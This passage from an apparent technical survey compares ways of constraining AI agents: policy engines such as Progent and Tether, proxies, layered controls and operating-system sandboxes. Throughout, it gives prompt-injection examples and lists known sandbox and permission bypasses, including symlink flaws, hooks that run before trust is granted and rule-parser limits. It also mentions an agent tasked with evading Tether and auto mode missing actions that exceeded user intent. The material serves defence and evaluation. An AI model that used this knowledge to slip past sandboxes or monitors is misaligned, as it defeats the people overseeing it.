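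The rule about outside information can flag harmless actions, because it applies whether or not the source contained an attack. In tests on ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The false alarm rate was 5.13% for tasks with three or more tools and zero for simpler ones. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove these alarms but also let through any instructions someone had planted in an article.

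SEAgent's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo likewise depends on correct labels, which don't change while the agent runs. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule can let a harmful action through. Silverlock's design and Progent block actions by default, so a forgotten rule stops legitimate work instead.

Progent is designed to avoid both problems by having a model write narrow rules for each task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two sets of rules and determines that the new set would allow additional calls. Progent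 therefore requires approval before applying the new rules.

The agent then learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This removes permissions without adding any, so Progent applies it automatically. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that writes the rules, allowing the agent to send email would add a permission and would therefore need approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that without approval, the set of calls open to the agent can only shrink.

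The solver can detect an expansion but can't determine whether it serves the user or an attacker. The approver decides that, and an organisation can set it to refuse every expansion, accept every expansion or ask a person. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person need not cause constant interruptions. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%.

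*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't address attacks on the agent's text replies. It also warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Having a model write the rules saves labour, but the solver only compares each update with the previous rules, so it can't check whether the first set was right.

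### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A request to send a report may be harmless at the start of a task and dangerous after the agent has opened a confidential file. A check that looks at each call alone has to give the same answer both times. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit did not yet detect harmful sequences of calls that its rules allowed individually.

Silverlock uses the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when the agent reaches protected data. In the main example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to colleagues. At first, it may also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. The agent can then read the two ledgers and post the summary, but can no longer contact the processor.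 A ledger entry contains planted instructions to attach the account history to a support case. The harness refuses the call, and the network would refuse a direct connection.

Unlike Progent, the ratchet never restores permissions during a task, even with a person's approval. Work that needs them has to start as a new task, and any protected data that goes into it keeps its restrictions. This prevents an attacker from exploiting the approval step, but makes the system less flexible. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless actions too. The summary could also leak data if its format allowed free text, so the example limits it to a status and totals.

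### Tether: labels that follow the data

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tracks individual files instead of putting the whole task into a restricted state. In their example, an agent has access to a sensitive inventory file and a harmless status report. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, which Tether also allows because nothing has left the computer. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it because the report now contains the inventory.

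Tether gives each file a confidentiality label, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. It also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, T for the label of the context, and a ⊔ b for the stricter of two labels. The main updates are:

- When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- When the agent writes to f, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
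- When a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ the label of g's folder.

A typical rule allows an upload of f only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public or the destination is on an approved list. Every copy of a file keeps the original's label, but copying doesn't change T, since the contents never enter the model's context. The agent can therefore move a sensitive file and still upload unrelated public ones.

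Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable layer over the file system and recording its requests to the operating system. A proxy holds outgoing network requests. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first, even if it doesn't.

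Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify two groups of claims. Four concern the rule engine under any policy:

- Adding a permissive rule to a policy can't override a denial by another of its rules.
- No rule or grant can bypass a policy that another policy requires.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the result.
- A refused action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.

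The other seven claims concern the 24-rule policy used in the experiments. For example, Secret data never enters the context of an agent that started without any, and it never leaves the local machines. Once an agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, it can't gain administrator privileges. The remaining claims are that the policy protects system files and restricts network destinations. The claims hold for action sequences of any length.

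All these proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Sistla and colleagues tested whether Tether translates real commands into the right abstract actions, but did not prove that it always does. They used randomly generated workflows and an agent instructed to get around Tether. The tests found errors, including one in the handling of hard links, which let one file have two names. The attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

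In recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Seventeen of these false alarms came from commands that open secret files incidentally, such as a search through every folder. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and had a false alarm rate of 9.7%.

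The scope excludes background processes, database operations and attacks that consist of bad code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal check can make. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the false alarm rate may be higher elsewhere. In the parser job, the approved tests connect to a database. Tether can't yet follow data through a database, and its stricter policy would block the connection.

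### Agenra: permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses rules about how often an agent may act, where it found a recipient's address and which tool produced the data it wants to send. In the paper's example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The text must come from a tool that selects the public fields, the address must come from a designated directory, and the agent may make only one attempt. Agenra counts the attempt before it runs the mail tool, so the agent can't retry if the tool fails.

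When permissions have a limited number of uses, giving an agent more access can stop it from doing something it could do before. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, its second lets it delete file A once, and the check uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The second covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again, which nobody intended. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and the fault is visible only when someone considers the order of the calls.

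This complicates the claim that one policy file is easy to audit. Shivakumar and colleagues offer a tool that checks whether a change to the rules preserves every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. In a test on 51 changes that they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved every sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change may still be unsafe because it can allow new sequences. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second message.

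Proofs in Lean show that certified changes preserve the old sequences, and that an approved argument came from the tool the rule names. For a limited class of rules, they also show that a public message contains no confidential data unless a trusted tool released it. Another proof shows that the search for unsafe sequences finds every one up to a chosen length in a finite model of the tools.

The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time. Those about rule changes also assume that outside services return the same results before and after the change. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the Lean program. They also do not establish that the tool for selecting public fields removes every secret, so a faulty tool could still leak the report.

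### Two tests of checks outside the model

Uppala tested whether models would stay within their permissions when only an instruction restricted them. The study used a registry of 507 tools in areas such as payments, analytics and messaging, and 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool from a forbidden area. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the controls and issue a refund. For each task, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools, drawn from both the permitted area and the forbidden one.

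| Share of tasks with an unauthorised call | No restriction | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy had zero failures almost entirely because of how it works. It removes every forbidden tool from the list before the model sees it, and the study counts a failure only when the model selects a forbidden tool. If the model named a hidden tool anyway, a second check would block it when the tool is called. Uppala describes the zero as a result "by construction". Running more tasks would not make the result more convincing, but it could be false in practice if a tool were labeled with the wrong area.

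The other two columns are real measurements, but they probably overstate the danger. Uppala required the models to choose a tool every time. In a separate test, models were free to make no call, and 100 of the requests had no suitable permitted tool. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these cases, and Llama in 13%. These requests were different from the 200 adversarial ones, so the figures don't give a corrected failure rate, but they suggest that forcing a choice matters a lot for some models. All three models are also small or older.

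The same follow-up included 140 legitimate requests. The proxy refused no authorised calls, but the models' success rates changed when fewer tools were visible to them. Llama's completion rate rose from 73.6% with no restriction to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested, including database commands hidden in text, attempts to reach sensitive files and planted instructions. They drew the attacks from published techniques of the kinds that AEGIS's 22 patterns target, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the patterns work as intended. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants, and they did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

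AEGIS also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. At that rate, an agent that made 200 calls in a task would trigger two or three false alarms, though it might trigger many more or none depending on how often it queries databases.

Neither test measures whether an agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use. A payments agent that refunds the wrong customer would count as a success for Uppala's proxy, and the call might not match any AEGIS pattern. Neither study looked for ways to reach the same resource without going through the check. Most importantly here, neither compared a shared check with separate filters that enforce the same rules. Uppala compared the proxy with a written instruction and with no restriction, and Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS alone. Their results favour enforcing rules outside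 the model, but separate filters also do that.

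## The case for separate, overlapping controls

If every action goes through a single check, nothing else can stop an action that the check wrongly allows. Some security engineers think this risk outweighs the convenience of keeping all the rules in one place. They prefer several controls that work in different ways, so that a mistake in one doesn't necessarily defeat the others.

In the parser job, four controls could keep the agent from leaking a database password. A path rule depends on the file's location, a command rule on the text of the command, and a network rule on the destination. A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like passwords or keys, and might find the password in the draft pull request whichever file it came from. If the developer forgets the path rule and the agent reads the file, the network rule can still block a connection to an unfamiliar address, and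 the scanner can hold up the pull request.

A shared check could also use all four kinds of information, just as AgentGuard uses several, but a single bug could disable the whole check because it would be one program with one set of rules.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to calculate the benefit of layers. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, the attack gets past all of them with probability *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*, but only if the layers fail independently. Two such layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred. The book adds that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also recommends layers, calling for independent controls that cover one another's failures.

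### Two keys or one small lock

Separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, is the classic argument for this view. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key because different people or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes. In the parser job, a change reaches production only if the agent proposes it and a colleague approves it.

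Their principle of economy of mechanism supports using one simple check. A mistake that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users don't try improper paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is small. With four filters, they have to inspect four programs and the ways they interact. Under a third principle, least common mechanism, designers should minimise the machinery that all users depend on, since a mistake there can harm everyone. This again supports separation. Saltzer and Schroeder didn't rank these principles, and described them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

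Separation of privilege supports using separate filters only where both apply to the same action. Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox mostly cover different routes to a file, and an attacker needs only one open route. Using both covers routes that either alone would miss, but if one fails, the other usually won't block the same route.

### Anthropic's three components

Anthropic divides its defences among the environment in which the agent runs, the model, and the outside content that the agent can reach.

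Environment defences include sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls. If a credential never enters the sandbox, neither a careless request nor a planted instruction can extract it from there. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into launching a harmful prompt, Anthropic concluded that only this kind of defence could have worked. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

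Model defences such as training, system prompts and classifiers can stop a harmful action that every access rule permits, like deleting the wrong file in a folder the agent may edit, but they sometimes fail. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. Claude Code's auto mode missed about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

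Defences against malicious outside content limit what connected tools can do and scan what they return before the model reads it. Auditing a tool's code doesn't stop planted instructions, because a trustworthy GitHub connector can still return a README file that contains them. Anthropic prefers to scan results as they arrive, even though this takes time. If planted text leads the agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

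### Apache Magpie's layers

Apache Magpie is an Apache Software Foundation toolkit for maintaining software projects with the help of agents. Its security setup is meant for projects that handle sensitive material, such as reports of flaws that are not yet public. The toolkit's *Secure agent setup* describes four layers.

| Layer | What it covers that the others don't | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
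| Clean environment: a wrapper starts the agent with a short list of harmless variables | credentials that the developer's terminal would pass to every program | credentials stored in files |
| Shell sandbox: the operating system limits files, and a proxy limits network destinations | programs that open files or connections themselves | built-in tools, and commands exempt from the sandbox |
| Tool permissions: Claude Code refuses listed calls | built-in tools that try to read credential files | commands written in a form the rule doesn't match |
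| Forced confirmation: Claude Code asks before listed commands | changes that other people will see, such as a new pull request | a person who approves without reading |

Apache Magpie calls the sandbox and the tool permissions "complementary, not redundant". For many actions, only one layer gives real protection. Both the network proxy and a deny rule cover `curl`, a program for sending web requests, but the guide treats the deny rule as advisory and relies on the proxy. The proxy can't stop a leak through GitHub's command-line tool, because the project needs access to GitHub and the tool runs outside the sandbox. Forced confirmation is the main control for that tool. None of the four layers reliably keeps the agent from reading a password that someone pasted into an ordinary project file.

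Potiuk (2026), in *RFC-AI-0002*, explains the reasons for the design and describes two later additions. The first deals with reviewer fatigue. Checking thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts, and the user would be paying much less attention by the last one. For many operations, Magpie therefore offers a read-only command, which the user can let run unattended, and a command that can write, which needs the user's approval every time. The read-only command rejects writes without first consulting any policy file, because that file is in the project folder, where a sandboxed program could change it.

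The second addition is an optional hardware security key that the user must touch before it signs a change to the code. Of Magpie's layers, this is the closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's second key. The signing key is never a file on the computer, so neither an agent nor an attacker who has taken over the harness can copy it. The protection is weaker for 15 seconds after each touch, because the recommended setting accepts further signatures during that time without another touch.

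Magpie also illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mechanisms to be small. Potiuk's document lists unfiltered network traffic on macOS as an open gap, but according to the setup guide, the proxy filters traffic on macOS too. The guide also includes a warning that Claude Code's deny rules check only the first command in a chain, whereas in Anthropic's current documentation they apply to every command. When several layers change at different times, even the people who maintain them can struggle to describe what each one covers.

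### Established parts and custom ones

Anthropic's own failures suggest that some layers deserve more trust than others, and the company concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Across its products, the established components held. These were the hypervisors that run its virtual machines, a Linux filter called seccomp that limits which requests a program can make to the kernel, and gVisor, which handles such requests before they reach the host's kernel. The part that failed was a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself. It let an attacker's upload through because the upload went to an approved domain.

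The lesson is plausible, since attackers have been testing the established components for years, but the evidence comes from only a few incidents at one company. The proxy also followed its rule, because the upload's destination was on the list. An established proxy with the same list would have let the upload through, so the incident is as much evidence about the rule as about custom software.

If the lesson is right, it is a serious problem for a shared check. AEGIS, Progent and Tether are all new programs, and one mistake in any of them could affect every action it checks. Even Tether's proofs don't cover the code that interprets real commands. Layered setups have the same problem when people build the layers themselves. Magpie uses custom scripts to warn users when a command is about to run outside the sandbox, and Potiuk notes that the scripts could silently stop working if Claude Code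 renamed a field in its data.

### When layers fail together

Claude Code reads permission rules, sandbox settings and hooks from the same settings files. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded a downloaded project's settings at start-up and ran a hook from them before asking the user about trust, so forced confirmation did not help. Anthropic fixed each flaw by delaying the step involved until after the user accepts the folder.

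*CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a related flaw. Under some conditions, Claude Code's Linux sandbox failed to protect one of Claude Code's own settings files. Malicious code inside the sandbox could use that file to have commands run later outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. Three of Magpie's four layers (the sandbox, tool permissions and forced confirmation) depend on a single settings file, so a change to that file could weaken all three.

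Controls that look separate can also depend on the same parser. Claude Code's deny, ask and allow rules for shell commands rely on the same analysis of the command's text. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported that a limit in this analysis had turned some refusals into approval prompts. That left the user as the remaining control, and by Anthropic's count users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

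The file and network limits also both depend on the harness. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that planted text or a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox, which removes both limits. Both also depend on the computer's kernel. Anthropic's deployment guide notes that a kernel flaw could let a program escape the sandbox, and suggests gVisor or a separate virtual machine for users who need stronger isolation.

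### How much a second layer adds

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to give real assurance. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this for checks on proposed actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were harmful enough that a check should block them. One layer consisted of 174 rules that matched patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges.

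The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the harmful actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got past.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. Let *P* be the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and *g* the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The combination is then worth

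*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

layers. For the two judges, *P* is 5.2% and *g* is 10.5%, so *n* is about 1.3. Pairs of judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules plus one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

In these figures, an action counts as caught if a layer refers it to a person. When Yang counted referrals as misses, the gap between the two kinds of pair remained, but five other conclusions changed. One judge had referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person, so its miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%. A layer that mostly refers actions to a person is useful only if that person reads them carefully.

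Independent layers can still perform poorly. The rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions in areas such as cloud accounts and databases. Yang then tried an extra package of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Improving one layer may therefore not improve the combined system.

The results support combining different kinds of check more than adding more checks of the same kind. Yang found no significant link between the rule layer's errors and the judges' errors, but the data were too limited to rule one out. Nobody tried to defeat the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could look for an action that both the rules and the judges would miss. All five layers also worked from the text of the proposed action. A sandbox restricts what a program does when it runs, so its errors may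 have less in common with theirs, but Yang didn't test one.

### One written policy, several enforcement points

Supporters of a shared policy can reply that it can provide both consistency and a second line of defence. People can write the rules once and have several components enforce them, as Silverlock's design does with the harness and the network.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, uses separate, overlapping controls. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* describes one policy file with sections for files, processes and network access. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a proxy enforces the network rules, a Linux kernel feature called Landlock enforces the file rules, and seccomp blocks dangerous requests to the kernel. If the proxy has a bug, the file limits should still hold. OpenShell fixes the file and process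 rules when it creates a sandbox, but users can change the network rules while the agent works.

Each OpenShell network rule also lists the programs that may use a connection. In the parser job, the developer could let only the test program connect to the test database, although the agent could still edit the code that the test program runs. When a rule covers individual web requests, OpenShell by default logs a violation but lets the request through, so a reviewer also has to check that the rule is set to `enforce`.

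Claude Code does part of this, because its sandbox also enforces the harness's `Read` and `Edit` denials, as Anthropic explains in its sandboxing guide.

*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a compiler that turns one policy file into rules for four kinds of system: the gateway that chooses a model for each request, the software that directs an agent's steps, the points where agents call MCP tools, and the network rules of a computer cluster. If someone changes a threshold in the file, the next compilation changes it everywhere. The compiler also checks for contradictions, such as a tool that needs a network address the policy doesn't open. When the paper appeared in March 2026, only the gateway version was in production.

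A single policy prevents separate sets of rules from becoming inconsistent, but it also copies any mistake to every enforcement point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier gives a real attack a low risk score, their system will make the wrong decision and keep an orderly record of it. Every gate that relies on that classifier could make the same mistake. Similarly, if the developer leaves `.env` out of the only policy, the harness and the kernel will both allow the agent to read it. If a database administrator has separately restricted the database password in that file to connections from the company's test machines, that restriction could still prevent an outsider from using the password, because it doesn't come from the developer's policy.

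## The case for enforcing limits in the operating system

AEGIS, Progent and Claude Code's permission rules check a request before anything runs. The effects of a shell command can be hard to predict from its text. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter meant to prevent deletion would have to recognise several shell commands, Python functions and many other ways of removing a file. All these methods end in a request to the operating system, so a limit at that level works without recognising the command.

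Anthropic makes the same case more broadly. Agents still "read files, open sockets, and spawn processes", even if they may be a new kind of software, and engineers have mature tools for limiting all of these actions. (A socket is an endpoint through which programs communicate, often over a network.) Limits in the operating system also apply to the programs an agent starts. OpenAI notes that when Codex runs Git, a package manager or a test runner, the command inherits the sandbox's boundaries.

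Another reason to enforce limits in the operating system, given in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), is that a program controlling file access from outside the kernel has to reproduce the kernel's rules and track its current state. The program may get the rules wrong, or the state may change between the program's check and the action.

### What each mechanism restricts

A program can open a file only by making a system call to the kernel, which can deny the request. Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp all use the computer's kernel to restrict a program, while gVisor and virtual machines put a second kernel between the program and the computer's kernel.

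Seatbelt, part of macOS, applies allow and deny rules to a process and every process it starts. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, uses rules that deny everything by default and then allow what each process needs, according to its *The Mac Sandbox*. The rules can cover file paths, network hosts and ports, and which programs may run (jmmv.dev, 2019). However, a process can keep using any file it opened before the rules took effect. Apple had deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool by 2019, but Claude Code and Codex still rely on Seatbelt.

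On Linux, both products use bubblewrap. It starts a program with an empty file system, and whoever launches the program chooses which folders to add and whether to make them read-only. It can also hide the computer's other processes and cut off the network. Bubblewrap's maintainers describe it as "not a complete, ready-made sandbox", because the protection depends entirely on the options chosen at launch. A single careless addition can undo that protection, such as a connection to a system service that starts programs, through which code in the sandbox may be able to run commands outside it.

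Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process give up some of its own access. The process lists the folders and TCP ports (numbered channels for network connections) that it will still use, and the limits also apply to any process it starts later. A Landlock rule can only grant access, and a file is accessible if any rule on its path grants it. A rule that grants access to the parser project therefore grants access to `.env` too. To exclude that file, the developer would have to grant access to the project's other files and folders one by one. Salaün lists actions that Landlock can't yet restrict, such as changing a file's owner or permissions. Landlock's network rules cover ports but not addresses, so they can limit a program to the port for encrypted web traffic but not to one website.

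Seccomp filters system calls by their number and by the values passed directly with them. It can't filter by file path, because a program passes only the memory address where the path is stored. Seccomp can therefore block all calls that open files, but it can't block access to `.env` while allowing access to the parser code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as one component of one.

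A program limited by any of these four mechanisms still makes system calls to the host's kernel, where a bug could let it escape. gVisor, a rewritten version of much of Linux that runs as an ordinary program, reduces this exposure by handling those calls itself. For example, when a sandboxed process requests its own process number, gVisor supplies it without involving the host. Other requests, such as reading a file on the host, can lead gVisor to make its own system call, but it never passes the program's call through. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, an attacker would need to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel to escape. The main drawback is that programs can't use kernel features that gVisor lacks.

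A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor manages its access to the real hardware. This is usually the strongest form of isolation, but it requires memory for the second system and time to start it. Both can be small, as in *Firecracker*, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service. Its virtual machines each add less than 5 MB of memory and start running an application in under 125 milliseconds.

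| Mechanism | What it restricts | What the program still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | files, network connections and programs | the kernel and everything the rules allow |
| bubblewrap | which folders, processes and networks a program can see | the kernel and everything added to the sandbox |
| Landlock | access to folders and TCP ports | the kernel and any actions Landlock doesn't cover |
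| seccomp | which system calls a program can make | the kernel and any file the remaining calls can open |
| gVisor | direct contact with the host's kernel | the processor, a few indirect system calls, and any folders or connections the operator adds |
| Virtual machine | direct contact with the host's kernel and devices | the processor, the hypervisor, and any folders or connections the operator adds |

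The table's order is only a rough guide to strength. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualization doesn't automatically make a system safer, because the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine reliably stops attacks that exploit the processor itself.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out login keys it can read. Without file limits, it could alter system files to regain access to the network.

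### Finding the real file behind a path

Different paths can lead to the same file. A symbolic link, for example, is a small file that contains another path, and when a program opens the link, the kernel follows that path. Suppose the parser repository contains a link named `sample-config` that points to `.env`. A check that compares only the text `sample-config` with a rule about `.env` finds no match and allows the request, and the kernel then opens `.env`.

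The check therefore has to resolve the path to its final location before comparing it with the rule. This means following every link, including links to folders in the middle of the path, and handling `..`, which moves up one folder.

Claude Code has had two flaws of this kind, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (versions before 1.0.120) and the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026, versions before 2.1.7). In both cases, Claude Code could read a file that the user had denied it if it had access to a link pointing to that file. Anthropic fixed both flaws, but the second came after the first fix, which supports Salaün's point that the kernel's behaviour is hard to reproduce in another program.

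Even a check that resolves the path correctly can fail if another process changes a link before the file opens. On Linux, a program can avoid this by having the kernel resolve and open the path in one operation. The Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes a system call with an option that makes the kernel refuse the request if any part of the path leads outside a chosen folder.

Sandboxes also benefit from the kernel's handling of paths. In bubblewrap, a symbolic link can lead only to files visible inside the sandbox. Landlock attaches its rules to folders, so the rules still apply when a program reaches a folder by another name. It also blocks moving or linking a file into a different folder if the file would gain access rights there.

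### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic isolates agents differently in three products, partly because the products' users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, inside a temporary container on the company's servers. gVisor isolates the container, whose files last only for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic is mainly protecting its own systems and keeping customers separate from one another. Before launch, its engineers spent most of their time on conventional security work, such as configuring networks and controlling how internal services log in to each other. The drawback is that Claude can't work directly with the user's files and has no lasting workspace.

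Claude Code runs on the user's computer because it needs the files there. At first, it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Users soon paid less attention to the requests, and Anthropic added a sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Commands inside the sandbox can write to the project folder, but they can't use the network until the user approves a domain. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevents.

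Claude Cowork also runs on the user's computer, but Anthropic designed it for general office work. Its users may not know how to read a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine built with Apple's or Microsoft's virtualization software. The virtual machine can access only a `.claude` folder and a workspace folder that the user selects. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

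Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, and company administrators can restrict which folders users can choose. The no-delete mode presumably still lets an agent replace a document's contents. Zhong and colleagues found slightly more reports of harmful writing than of deletion. Even a read-only mount of the parser project would let code in the virtual machine read `.env`.

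Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant exceptions the way Claude Code's harness can. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside, so Claude can now respond to the user and help diagnose such a failure. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits what the agent's code can reach.

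Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they do.

Companies that evaluated Cowork also noticed that its virtual machine appears as one opaque process to endpoint detection software, which their security teams use to monitor the programs on a computer for signs of an attack. Administrators can export logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. A team that relies on live monitoring may have to choose between stronger isolation and the ability to spot an attack while it is happening.

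### Where sandboxes fall short

Zhong and colleagues argue that sandboxes are often too strict for legitimate work and too permissive about the files inside them. Users have reported that sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Anthropic says that Docker, a program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox.

Claude Code, like Codex and Cursor, can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to its usual permission rules. Users can turn this off, but then any command that can't run in the sandbox fails unless it is on the list of excluded commands. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to leave the sandbox lead some people to disable it entirely.

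Anything the agent needs has to be inside the sandbox, where the agent can misuse it. For example, the agent can delete source code in a writable project or leak a password that the tests require. In the incident where Anthropic's proxy allowed an upload to an approved domain, the files came from a folder the user had mounted in Cowork. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to accept requests to Anthropic's own service only if they carry the virtual machine's session token.

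Files that an agent writes inside a sandbox can also cause harm later, when trusted programs outside it read or run them.

Users also have to choose most limits before the command starts. At launch, Docker and bubblewrap set which paths the program can access, so changing those paths means restarting it. With Landlock, a running process can add restrictions but can't remove any. Suppose a build is halfway done when it needs a settings file in the user's home folder. If the sandbox excludes that file, the build fails, and the user has to change the rules and rerun it.

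Seccomp can pause a system call and let another program decide whether to allow it. But to check a file path, that program has to read it from the memory of the supervised process, which may be able to change the path after the check. The Linux kernel documentation warns about this problem.

### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits on top of the computer's normal one, to make file limits easier to adjust and mistakes easier to undo. It is named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without approval prompts. The harness sends each of the agent's commands through YoloFS, which appears to the command as the whole disk. It works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

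YoloFS holds back, or stages, every change to a file until the user accepts it. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the changes to the copy. It keeps a map of whether each changed path now leads to a stored copy, another place on the real disk, or nothing. It also adds each change to a journal.

In the paper's example, a folder named `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. A program writes new contents to `x`, deletes `y`, and renames `x` to `y`. It then moves the whole folder to `c/b`. The agent now sees the new `y` and the old `z` in `c/b`, but the real disk hasn't changed. YoloFS doesn't need to copy `z`, because its map connects the new location to the original folder.

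At the end of the session, the user sees that the folder has moved, `x` is gone and `y` has different contents. The user can then discard the changes, leave them staged or commit them to the real disk, which the agent can't do itself.

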